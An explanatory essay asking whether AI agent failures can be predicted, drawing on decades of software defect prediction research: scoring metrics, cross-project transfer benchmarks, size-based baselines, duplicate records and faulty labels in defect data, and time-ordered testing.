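# Can AI agent failures be predicted? Evidence from software defect prediction

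## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

Software defect prediction uses measurements of code and a project's history to estimate which parts of a program contain bugs. Researchers have trained models to do this for decades. Since about 2025, researchers have tried something similar for AI agents, systems in which a language model works on a problem by using software tools. They try to predict which problems an agent will fail to solve, detect which attempts are going wrong, and estimate how often failures will occur once many people use the system.

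### Defect prediction

A software team cannot test and inspect everything before a release. A defect predictor helps the team choose where to look. According to *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), it is a classification model that estimates how likely a file is to have defects after release.

Many researchers have moved from predicting defects in whole files or packages to predicting them in single code changes. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues explain why in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models* (2015). The largest files and packages tend to contain the most bugs, so a predictor at that level keeps recommending them, but carefully rereading a huge file that many people have edited is impractical. A single change is usually small, and its author still remembers the reasons for it. Making a prediction for each change when the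 developer submits it is called just-in-time defect prediction.

The inputs are mostly simple counts. Kamei and colleagues list 14 of them for a change. Some describe the change's size (lines added, lines deleted, length of the file beforehand), and others describe how widely it is spread over files, directories and subsystems. One records whether the change fixes an earlier bug, because fixes introduce new bugs more often than new features do. The rest cover the author's experience and the history of the files, such as how many developers have edited them and how recently. *KG-Commit* (2026) still treats this kind of list as standard. Researchers also distinguish product metrics, which describe the code itself (its length or complexity), from process metrics, which describe how people have changed it. Both are easy to collect. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2020) points out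 that product metrics can be extracted with a lightweight parser and process metrics from a project's version history.

A predictor also needs past examples with known answers, but nobody knows on the day of a change whether it is buggy. Researchers wait until someone fixes a bug, then use the version history to trace it back to the change that introduced it. They usually do this with the SZZ algorithm, a heuristic that makes mistakes. Until the fix arrives, the code counts as clean. In the 11 open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, the share of changes identified as buggy in this way ranged from 5% in Mozilla to 44% in Rhino.

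Predictions are meant to help people use inspection time better. In an earlier study, Kamei and co-authors estimated that carefully inspecting 20% of changes could keep up to 35% of the bug-introducing ones from reaching users. Picking changes at random would catch about 20% of them.

### Agents, tasks and runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) describes as a framework of tools, system prompts and often a retrieval system. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold a "harness" and likewise treats a test of an agent as a test of both parts together.

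A task is one problem with a rule for deciding whether the agent solved it. The most common source of coding tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests then check that the problem is fixed and nothing else broke. A good rule is based on what the agent did, regardless of what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

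A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. At each step, the model receives everything in the run so far and writes a response, often with a request to use a tool. The tool returns a result, and the loop repeats. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is) and ran every combination ten times on all 500 tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all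 five times.

An agent's score can also vary between runs of the same office task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. So an agent has a success rate on each task, and a single run is one sample from it.

### Three prediction problems

People who speak of predicting agent failure may mean any of three things.

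Benchmark designers and users may want to know which tasks an agent will fail before it starts. One evaluation on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, and the designer of a new set of tasks would like to know how hard they are without paying that for every agent. Ge and colleagues address this problem with item response theory, a model from educational testing that compares an agent's ability with a task's difficulty. Such estimates can also help a user decide whether to attempt a task or which model to give it to.

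People running an agent may also want to predict, during a run, whether that run will fail. A monitor that could predict this would let someone stop or restart the run, or call in a human, before it used up more money. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) insist on separating this from task difficulty in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Knowing that an agent fails a task half the time is useful for planning, but it gives no reason to stop one run of that task rather than another.

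The remaining problem is to predict how often a failure will occur once a system is in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before users send billions a day. If a harmful response occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, while a million queries in real use will produce about ten. The aim is to estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in the test, without having to predict which queries will cause them.

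### Recall, precision and accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items fail, where an item may be a file, a change or a run. A predictor flags 75 of the 100 failures and 225 of the 900 items that are fine.

| | Fails | Does not fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor flags, here 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 25%. Precision is the share of flagged items that fail, which is 75 of 300, or 25%, so three flags in four are false. Accuracy is the share of all items that the predictor gets right, which is 750 of 1,000, or 75%. Accuracy is not very informative when failures are rare, because a rule that always predicts success is 90% accurate here but never finds a failure.

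Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If recall stays at 75% and false alarms at 25%, but only ten of the 1,000 items fail, precision drops to about 3%. Gray, Bowes and colleagues give a real case from defect prediction in *Further Thoughts on Precision*. The NASA data set PC2 has 5,589 modules, of which 23 are defective. A 2007 study by Menzies, Greenwald and Frank reported 72% recall and 14% false alarms on this data set. At those rates, the model flagged about 796 modules to find about 17 defective ones, a precision of 2%.

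Zhang and Zhang concluded that such models were not good enough for practical use. Dekhtyar, Menzies and two others (2007) replied that with so few defects, high recall often means lower precision, and that low-precision detectors are useful in many domains. Their argument has some merit, since reading a module may take little effort compared with dealing with a serious bug after release. It is harder to answer Gray and colleagues' finding that sorting the PC2 modules by length and flagging the longest 796 gives the same result as the trained model.

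Agent data often have the opposite imbalance. In the three main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 52%, 58% and 83% of runs failed. At a failure rate of 83%, the predictor from the example would have a precision of about 94%, but flagging every run would already give 83%.

Recall and precision don't account for the effort of checking each flagged item, and a long file takes longer to check than a short one. Defect researchers therefore also use effort-aware measures. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (Esposito, 2025) describes one such measure, the share of defective items that a team finds by inspecting the first 10% or 20% of the code in the order the predictor suggests.

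### AUROC, calibration and the Brier score

Most predictors give each item a risk score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Recall and precision depend on the threshold. AUROC, which many papers call AUC, doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

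If the predictor in the example has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC is 0.75. It is still 0.75 when only ten items fail and precision is 3%. This stability makes AUROC convenient for comparing data sets, but Gray and colleagues criticize it for the same reason: when failures are rare, a predictor with a good AUROC can produce a list of almost entirely false alarms. For agents, researchers can compute AUROC across the runs of many tasks (pooled AUROC) or only between failed and successful runs of the same task by the same agent (within-task AUROC), and the two can differ widely.

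A risk score can also serve as a probability. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed failure rates, so that about 30% of the runs given a 30% risk of failure fail. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

The Brier score does depend on calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0, so lower is better. Treating the flags in the example as certainties gives the wrong prediction for 250 of the 1,000 items, for a Brier score of 0.25. Assigning each flagged item its true risk of 25%, and every other item 3.6% (25 in 700), lowers the score to 0.080 without changing the ranking. For comparison, predicting 10% for every item scores 0.090. That forecast is perfectly calibrated overall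 but doesn't help in choosing which items to check.

Good probabilities are hard to get from defect data. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) attributes this partly to the rarity of defects, wrong labels and patterns specific to one project. Researchers often compensate for the rarity by adding synthetic examples of defective code to the training data, which may also affect the probabilities.

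### Leakage, dataset shift and transfer

A paper's reported score can be misleading if its test has leakage, which means that training or testing used information nobody would have when making the prediction. In defect prediction, the same files often appear in both the training version and the test version of a program, and *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) shows that copying each file's old label does about as well as the best models. For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one predictor scored 0.630 when they applied it a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 when they applied it at a fixed step with a similar number of turns available. The first score was higher because the quarter mark depends on the run's length, which nobody knows until the run is over.

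*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) defines dataset shift as a difference between the data a predictor learned from and the data it is later used on. The cause can be time or a change of place. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) summarises Turhan's list of six kinds of shift in software engineering, including a change in the inputs and a change in how common defects are. The difference between Mozilla, where 5% of changes are buggy, and Rhino, where 44% are, is an example of the latter. For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that failed runs were easier to tell from successful ones when the model was weak (a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest) than when it was strong (0.44 and 0.49 for the top two).

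A predictor transfers if it succeeds on projects, tasks or agents outside its training data. Defect predictors have a weak record of transfer. When Kamei and colleagues trained one on the project Bugzilla and tested it on Maven-2, its AUROC was 0.38, which is worse than guessing, while a predictor trained on Maven-2 itself reached 0.83. A published monitor for agents had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.55 over the first thirty steps when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on a different collection of runs.

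### Why compare the two fields

The question is how well agent failures can be predicted, and whether the long record of defect prediction is a guide to what will go wrong and what will help. The comparison is natural because researchers in both fields have many items, some of which fail, and too little time or money to check them all. They also train predictors on past failures and use the same scores. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count defect-risk estimation as an earlier form of prediction before a program runs.

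It is less clear whether the lessons of defect prediction carry over to agents. People find a given bug in a given version of a program once, and they can't rerun the project's history to see whether the developer would have made the same mistake again. But anyone with the budget can run an agent on the same task ten times. Researchers can therefore measure the failure rate directly instead of predicting it, and compare failed and successful runs of the same agent on the same task. Because these runs can end differently, part of the outcome is chance, which no predictor can foresee from the task alone.

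Labels also arrive sooner for agents than for software. Automated tests can mark an agent's run as soon as it ends, whereas a bug takes about a year on average to fix, according to Esposito's summary of earlier studies. But agents also change faster than most software projects. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year, so newer agents can solve many of the tasks recorded as failures in a year-old training set.

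## Cross-project defect prediction: 622 trials and a test of 24 methods

A new software project has no record of past defects, so a team that wants a predictor has to train it on other projects. Agent developers face a similar problem when the only recorded failures come from a different benchmark. Defect researchers have tried many ways to make this kind of transfer work.

### The 2009 experiment

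In *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann describes an experiment that five researchers published in 2009. They used 28 data sets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, the Eclipse programming environment and the SQL Server database. They ran 622 trials, in each of which they trained a predictor on one data set and tested it on another. They left out pairs that made no sense, such as training on Eclipse 3.0 to predict defects in the earlier version 2.1.

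Most inputs were measured relative to the amount of code, so that a project would not look risky just because it was big. They included the shares of lines that developers had added, deleted or modified, and the number of bugs found per line of code before release. A trial counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 trials (3.4%) succeeded.

This rule is hard to meet even when the training and test data come from the same project. Zimmermann also lists six such predictors from an earlier Microsoft study, and only two had both precision and recall above 0.75. So some of the 601 failed trials may have produced mediocre but usable predictors.

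Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers written largely in C and C++, but defect prediction between them worked in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88 on Internet Explorer, which is a success by most standards. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox, so it missed 96% of the defective code.

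Zimmermann leaves the reason open and asks whether Internet Explorer would predict Firefox with different inputs. The wider results suggest a possible explanation, because precision and recall tended to be higher when the test project had more pre-release bugs for its size than the training project. A predictor learns what level of bugs or changes is suspicious. If that level is common in the new project, the predictor flags a lot of code. If it is rare, the predictor flags almost nothing, which would fit the recall of 0.04. Swapping the two projects reverses the effect.

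### Choosing a similar project

The 2009 team recorded each system's domain, company, development process and other characteristics. They then ran 375 statistical tests to see which similarities between the training project and the new one went with better predictions.

Domain was a weak guide to how well a model trained on one project predicted defects in another. Accuracy was higher when both projects were in the same domain, but precision and recall did not differ significantly. Precision was higher and accuracy lower when both systems came from Microsoft, and recall was lower when both came from Apache. Process mattered somewhat more: if both projects used code reviews, precision and recall were higher, though accuracy was lower. Recall was lower, however, when both projects used the same programming language.

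Recall and accuracy moved in opposite directions in many of these comparisons. That can happen when a predictor flags more or less code without getting better at telling defective code from sound code. Some of the similarities may therefore have affected how much code the predictors flagged rather than how well they told the two apart.

The team also combined the characteristics in decision trees, which a developer could use to pick a training project. In the tree for recall, the best group reached 0.728, below the 0.75 needed for success. The experiment later won a test-of-time award, and Zimmermann and Nagappan then gave a keynote on it, *Cross-project Defect Prediction* (2019).

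### Filtering the training data

A developer can also take data from many projects and adjust it, instead of looking for one good project. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Project Defect Prediction With Meta-Learning* (Porto, Minku and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three types of method: those that filter the training data, those that transform it and those that give some of it more weight. These methods use measurements of the new project's code, which are available as soon as the code exists, but they don't require data on which of its modules are defective.

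*On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, by Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, introduced the best-known filter. They first trained predictors on six NASA projects and tested them on a seventh, without any filter. Median recall was 97%, compared with 75% for predictors trained on the project's own data, but the median false alarm rate was 64% rather than 29%. They showed these results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept so many false alarms.

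Turhan and colleagues blamed irrelevant examples. The measurements of a complicated search algorithm, say, are not much help in judging a function that adds two numbers. Their filter works as follows:

1. Take a module from the new project and compute its distance from every module in the other projects, using all the measurements they share (17 to 19 counts of things like lines and branches).
2. Keep the ten nearest modules.
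3. Repeat this for every module in the new project, pool the results and remove duplicates.
4. Train the predictor on the pool.

On the NASA project KC1, the filter cut the median false alarm rate from 60% to 24%, but recall also fell, from 94% to 65%. A predictor trained on KC1's own data had 82% recall and a 35% false alarm rate. All seven NASA projects showed this trade-off between recall and false alarms. Where the filtered data gave higher recall than local data, it also gave more false alarms. The filter did better on software for Turkish household appliances, where it matched the recall of local data on two of three projects with slightly fewer false alarms.

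Turhan and colleagues still preferred local data, and found that a team needs little of it. On five of the seven NASA projects, predictors trained on 100 modules did as well as those trained on more. The other two projects needed 200 and 300 modules. The researchers estimated that writing and testing 100 modules takes about two to four person-months, so they advised starting with filtered data from other projects and switching to local data after a few months. However, they drew the 100 modules at random from finished projects, and the first 100 modules of a real project may be less typical.

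### Standardizing, weighting and aligning

Standardization changes the measurements instead of discarding examples. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) describes an early version by Watanabe and co-authors (2008). They multiplied each measurement in the new project by its average in the training data, then divided by its average in the new project. If files average 100 lines in the training data and 300 in the new project, a 600-line file in the new project counts as 200 lines.

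Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu (2009) used medians instead. They took the logarithm of each measurement, which reduces the influence of a few very large files, and shifted the values by the difference between the projects' medians. A typical file in one project then looks like a typical file in the other.

Both versions assume that risky code is unusual for its own project. This seems reasonable if one team just writes longer files than another. But if the new project has complicated code throughout, and more defects because of it, standardization removes the difference in complexity that would have predicted those defects.

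Weighting keeps all the examples but counts some more than others. Ma and co-authors (2012) weight each training module by how many of its measurements fall within the range found in the new project. If s of its p measurements do, its weight is s/(p − s + 1)². With 20 measurements, a module with all 20 in range has a weight of 20, while one with 15 in range has a weight of about 0.4.

Transfer component analysis (TCA) replaces the measurements altogether. It computes how similar each module is to every other module in the old and new projects, then uses these similarities to derive a small number of new variables. These are chosen so that their averages are similar in the two projects but modules within each project still differ. The developer trains a predictor on these variables in the old project and applies it to the new one. TCA+, a version from 2013, first selects one of five options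 for rescaling the data, including leaving it unchanged. Shrikanth and Menzies (2021), in *Assessing the Early Bird Heuristic (for Predicting Project Quality)*, regard TCA+ as the previous state of the art.

TCA takes a lot of computation because its table of similarities grows with the square of the number of modules. Herbold and colleagues could run TCA+ on only the smallest of their five data sets within a limit of one day per result. Herbold (2018) tried again in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, using a computing cluster with up to 64 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. TCA+ still could not finish on a data set of 17,681 modules within the 48 hours allowed. The benchmarks therefore give little evidence on whether TCA+ beats simpler methods.

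### The benchmark of 24 methods

By 2015 there were dozens of such methods, but their inventors had tested them on different data and with different scores. Herbold and colleagues reimplemented 24 and ran them on 86 software products from five public data sets. For each product, they trained each method on the other products in its data set, leaving out other versions of the same project. They ranked the methods by AUROC and three other scores.

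The test of 24 methods also included simple comparisons: guessing at random, calling every module defective, and training on the other projects without any adjustment. Another comparison used cross-validation on the product's own data, repeatedly training on nine-tenths of the modules and testing on the rest. Cross-validation makes a predictor look better than it would be in practice, because a team doesn't have labels for nine-tenths of the version it is about to test.

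Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's median standardization ranked first. In the original ranking, Turhan's filter was second and Watanabe's standardization fourth, so three of the top four methods were at least seven years old. This surprised Herbold and colleagues, because researchers had repeatedly reported that other methods outperformed Turhan's filter.

The ranking had an error. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that a method could rank below another despite having a higher average AUROC. Herbold and colleagues found that a software package had returned a statistic other than the average ranks they expected, and that the ranking had counted too many methods as tied. They published new rankings in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017).

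Median standardization was still first, but its score fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.917. Cross-validation on the product's own data rose from the lower middle of the table to a close second. Watanabe's method dropped a lot. Using unadjusted data now scored higher than 17 of the proposed methods instead of 16, and only six methods scored higher than it did.

In the corrected results, the average AUROC on a data set of five Java products was 0.72 with unadjusted data, 0.77 with median standardization and 0.79 with the product's own data. On another set, of four open-source products, the figures were 0.63, 0.68 and 0.86. Standardization raised the average by about 0.05 on both sets. That closed most of the gap between unadjusted data and the product's own data on the first set, but much less of it on the second.

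The correction did not affect the test against the 2009 success rule. At least one of the 24 methods reached 0.75 on precision, recall and accuracy together on only 10 of the 86 products. Nine of those ten had fewer than 100 modules, so luck played a larger part. No method succeeded on more than four products. Calling every module defective also succeeded on four, because a few products consisted almost entirely of defective modules (99% in one case).

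Models trained on local data did not do much better, succeeding on 13 products, so transfer isn't the only difficulty. Herbold and colleagues also tried a looser rule that required 0.7 recall and 0.5 precision. Under that rule, the best transfer method succeeded on about 19 products, and calling everything defective succeeded on 18.

No method is best for every project, either. Porto and colleagues compared 31 methods on 47 versions of 15 projects. Four did well overall, but the best of the four varied by project. They then trained a model to choose a method for each project. It chose the best method more often than using any single method throughout would have, but its AUROC was not significantly better than that of the best single method.

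### Is it cheaper to call everything defective?

The scores in the first benchmark do not account for cost, so Herbold (2018) compared 26 methods on three cost measures, using two of the data sets. Predicting that everything is defective ranked first overall, with a score of 0.994 out of 1. The next best was a method that Herbold had set to aim for 100% recall, which is nearly the same strategy. Only six of the 26 methods were originally published with any evaluation of cost or effort.

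One measure assigns a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 15 for each missed defect, then divides the total by the number of modules. Herbold considered 15 cautious, since estimates in the literature run from 15 to 50. On the larger data set, predicting that every module was defective gave a penalty of 0.53 per module, compared with 2.92 for median standardization, the winner of the earlier benchmark.

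This result depends a lot on how common defects are. In the larger data set, 34% of modules were defective. At that rate, if each defective module has one defect, a predictor with 75% recall and a 25% false alarm rate costs 1.44 per module, while flagging every module costs 0.66. At a defect rate of 10%, the predictor costs 0.60 and flagging every module costs 0.90. If fewer than one module in 16 is defective, flagging nothing costs less than flagging everything. So Herbold's finding is a serious problem for predictors on data like these, but it doesn't show that prediction is pointless on a project with as few defects as Mozilla.

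A team that can't inspect everything gains nothing from a prediction that every module is defective. Herbold therefore used an effort-aware measure, the share of defects found when the team inspects at most 20% of the code. When modules have the same score, the team inspects the smallest first, so if all the scores are equal, it simply works from smallest to largest. Inspecting in this order found 34% of the defects in one data set and 32% in the other, and no method was significantly better.

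Several transfer methods tied with it, but mostly because their classifiers put all or nearly all modules in one class, so the modules were ordered by size. The ranking of methods by cost was almost uncorrelated (−0.047) with the ranking by AUROC and the other usual scores.

### Ranking by size alone

Length alone had already matched a trained model on NASA's PC2 data. In *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested whether module size could also match cross-project prediction methods. They used two rules that need no training data. ManualDown treats larger modules as more likely to be defective, and ManualUp treats smaller ones as more likely. They compared the rules with the published results of other researchers' methods, using the same data and scores. The size rules performed as well as or better than most of the methods, including many new ones.

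ManualDown and ManualUp are opposite rules, but both can do well because they suit different scores. ManualDown is good at picking out defective modules because a large module has more room for a defect. ManualUp can find more defects per line inspected because small modules are quick to read. I suspect that counting lines somewhat overstates ManualUp's advantage, since opening and understanding 50 tiny files takes more effort than their line count implies.

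Zhou and colleagues took the competing scores from the original papers, so their result can't be blamed on bad implementations of other people's methods. It means that a good cross-project score shows little until it is compared with the score from a ranking by size, but it doesn't rule out transfer.

### Defences of transfer and newer work

Some researchers have been less pessimistic. Nam, Fu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* that many recent studies had documented the success of cross-project prediction. They then attempted the harder task of transfer between projects that record different measurements. Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) re-examined Zhou's comparison in *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, focusing on inspection effort.

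The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers measure success differently. In *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that the field has no agreed baselines, thresholds or scores, which makes it hard or even impossible to measure progress by comparing published numbers.

I think Shrikanth and Menzies make the most useful case for transfer, and their method is very simple. They had used nearly 500 days of processor time to analyze more than 700,000 code changes without reaching a stable conclusion. They then studied 240 projects on GitHub and noticed that most buggy changes came early in a project's life. To identify defects in a project with little history, they trained a predictor on only the first 150 changes of another project from the same organization, with two measurements of size as its only inputs.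 It did at least as well as more elaborate methods.

This fits the other evidence quite well. Turhan and colleagues (Menzies among them) also found that a hundred or so examples were often enough, and Zhou and colleagues found that size carries much of the information. If so, most of what transfers between projects is a simple relation between size and defects, and elaborate methods have little else to use.

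These results all come from predictors that use counts, such as lines and changes. A language model can read the code itself, so the old scores are not a limit on what is possible now. Researchers are still publishing new methods, as in *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2026).

Some recent evidence comes from a related task, identifying bug reports that concern security. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) covers GPT, Gemini and several small models that the researchers trained for the task. One of the small models, DistilBERT, outperformed BERT, the larger model from which it derives, and scored 0.51 on a measure that combines recall with the false alarm rate (1 is perfect). All the models varied substantially in effectiveness across data sets.

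## Faulty labels, repeated records and time order in defect data

A defect predictor usually scores higher when its training data come from the project whose defects it has to predict. This is partly because a project's own history is a better guide than another project's. But faults in the data, or in the way researchers split it for testing, also inflated some published scores.

### Repeated records

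For years, many researchers tested their predictors on 13 public data sets from NASA. *Data Quality* (Shepperd, Song and colleagues, 2012) reports that 58 of the 208 studies in a review of the field used them. Each record describes one module of NASA software with a few dozen measurements and a label for whether the module was defective. The software is not public, so outsiders cannot check the records against the code.

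Many of the records are identical. In the largest set, PC5, Shepperd and colleagues found that 15,730 of 17,186 records matched another in every measurement and in the label. Gray (2012), in *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics*, explains that some of these matches may not be errors, because programs contain many tiny functions that only read or set one value, and these can easily have the same counts. Other records look like mistakes, such as the 4,841 of 9,466 modules in the set MC1 that are listed as having no lines of code.

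Duplicates are a problem because researchers usually test with random cross-validation. Nine-tenths of the records are in the training data each time, so a test record's copy will probably be there too. Gray ran this procedure 10,000 times on each NASA set. On average, 91% of the test records in PC5 also appeared in the training data, as did 84% in MC1 and 82% in PC2.

Gray used artificial data to measure how much repeated records could affect scores. The data had 1,000 records of ten random numbers each, half with one label and half with the other, so there was no pattern to learn. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, got 48% right. Gray then added copies of some records and tested again.

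| Share of records copied | Accuracy of the random forest |
|---:|---:|
| None | 48% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 88% |
| All | 95% |

Memorising repeated records is enough to explain the last figure. If every record has a duplicate, that duplicate is in the training data about nine times in ten, and the random forest can guess the remaining cases.

The effect depends on the type of predictor. Naive Bayes, a simple method that summarises each class instead of memorising examples, gained much less from the copies. *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* (2011), an earlier paper by Gray and co-authors, warns that most experiments on the NASA data may have reached erroneous findings. The artificial data show how large the effect can be, but not how large it was in any particular study. The risk was widespread, however. Shepperd and colleagues list four prediction experiments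 on these data that the field's leading journal published from 2007 to 2011, and none of the four removed duplicates.

Shepperd and colleagues don't think duplicates are always a fault. If a system does contain many identical modules, a predictor for that system will encounter them in use, so its correct predictions on them should count. If researchers want to know how well a method would work elsewhere, the duplicates make it look too good. This seems right, but it is hard to apply to NASA's data because nobody can tell the real duplicates from the errors. Gray suggests looking up repeated modules in a table of past answers and using the model for the rest, and insists that researchers report performance on seen and unseen records separately.

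The other popular source, the Jureczko collection, has the same problem. In *An empirical study of public data quality problems*, Sun, Li and Sun (2018) examined 65 releases of 32 projects and found identical records in 52 of the releases. In the worst release, three-quarters of the records duplicated another record. Every pair of releases from the same project also had records in common. Tests that train on one release and predict the next are exposed to this overlap between releases, but the test of 24 cross-project methods avoided it by leaving out other versions of the project under test.

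Newer data sets often contain the code itself instead of counts, which makes accidental matches less likely. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looked for copies in four collections of functions, some of which contain security vulnerabilities. Ignoring formatting, it compared each vulnerable test function with all the training functions. In CVEFixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data, and in BigVul 12.7% did. DiverseVul's creators had already removed duplicates, but 3.3% still had a copy because the creators had missed copies with different spacing. In Devign, only 0.6% had one. Copies therefore can't explain much of a high score on Devign, but its labels have a more serious fault.

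### Labels traced back from fixes

The SZZ algorithm traces a bug back from its fix in four steps:

1. Find a change that fixed a bug, usually because its description mentions a bug report.
2. Take the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
3. Search the version history for the change that last touched each of those lines.
4. Label those earlier changes as bug-introducing, leaving out any that came after the bug report.

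A developer who fixes a bug may tidy up nearby code in the same change, and SZZ wrongly attributes the bug to whoever wrote the tidied lines. It also picks the wrong person if the last one to touch a faulty line only corrected its indentation. If a fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no old line to trace.

Vulnerability researchers often use a similar shortcut. When a change fixes a vulnerability, they label the earlier version of every function it altered as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues checked how often such labels are right. For each of several collections, three of them examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable, along with the developers' discussions and the public record of the vulnerability, and decided by majority vote whether each label was correct. They took the figures for some collections from an earlier check by Chen and co-authors.

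| Collection | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct |
|---|---:|
| Devign | 24% |
| BigVul | 25% |
| CVEFixes | 52% |
| DiverseVul | 60% |
| SVEN | 94% |

A sample of 50 is small, and the true figure for Devign could easily be ten points higher or lower. The check was also strict. If a vulnerability was spread over several functions, none of them counted as vulnerable. Still, most of Devign's positive examples seem to be wrong, although paid annotators labelled the data. The annotators labelled whole changes as security-related, often mistakenly, and Devign then marked every function in those changes as vulnerable. SVEN checked each function by hand, which gave much better labels but for only 1,606 functions.

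These error rates don't carry over directly to SZZ, which labels changes instead of functions and covers all kinds of bugs. But both methods make labeling errors when a fix includes unrelated edits.

Ding and colleagues tried to label their own collection, PrimeVul, accurately without checking everything by hand. They labelled a function as vulnerable if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the experts' description in the public vulnerability record pointed to it. In samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. Other researchers use language models as filters. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, for which a model rates from 0 to 4 how likely a change is to fix a vulnerability, and ReposVul, which combines a model with code analysis tools.

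### Bugs that nobody has found

A "clean" label means only that nobody has fixed a bug in that code yet. *BioDefect* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can put contradictory labels into a data set. Suppose a project has functions A, B and C. A developer fixes a bug in B, and a researcher records the old version of B as defective and the unchanged A and C as clean. The next fix is to C, and the researcher records its old version as defective. C did not change between the two fixes, so the data set contains the same code labelled once as clean and once as defective.

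Xu and colleagues avoided this in their own data set of bioinformatics software bugs. They labelled the old version of each repaired function as defective and left the other functions at that moment unlabelled. The clean training examples came from a single release. For the program Scanpy, they treated every function in version 1.9.0 as clean, including those repaired later, because developers at the time could not have known about those repairs.

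For their test, Xu and colleagues counted 63 of the 941 functions in version 1.9.1 as defective because those functions needed a repair by version 1.10.1. The fixes ran from August 2022 to April 2024. If a predictor flags a bug that was still undiscovered at the end of that period, that prediction counts as a false alarm.

Clean labels are least reliable for the newest code, because people have had the least time to find its bugs. According to the studies that Esposito summarises, fixes take about a year on average, so a data set that ended last month will contain many buggy changes labelled clean.

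### Testing in time order

Random cross-validation also ignores dates. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three releases, from 2008, 2009 and 2010. Of the six ways to train on one release and test on another, three train on the later release, which Bangash and colleagues call "time travel".

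The timeline below shows two ways to divide five years of data.

```
                2019    2020    2021    2022    2023
Random split    train   TEST    train   train   TEST
Time-ordered    train   train   train   wait    TEST
```

In the random split, a predictor learns from 2021 and 2022 data before predicting defects for 2020. Its training data may contain later versions of the same files, including some that developers edited because of bugs found in 2020. In the time-ordered split, all the training data come before the test data.

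The waiting year gives people time to find bugs in the training code, so fewer of its clean labels are false. The labels must also stay as they were at the end of 2022. If a researcher corrects a 2021 label because of a fix in 2023, the training data again includes information from the future. Bangash and colleagues recommend waiting as long as it usually takes to report and fix a bug.

They tried time-ordered testing on five of the methods from the test of 24. They divided data from 14 open-source projects, with releases between 1999 and 2009, into six-month periods. They left one period empty between training and test, a shorter wait than the one-year average in Esposito's summary. They then varied the dividing date and the number of periods used on each side of it.

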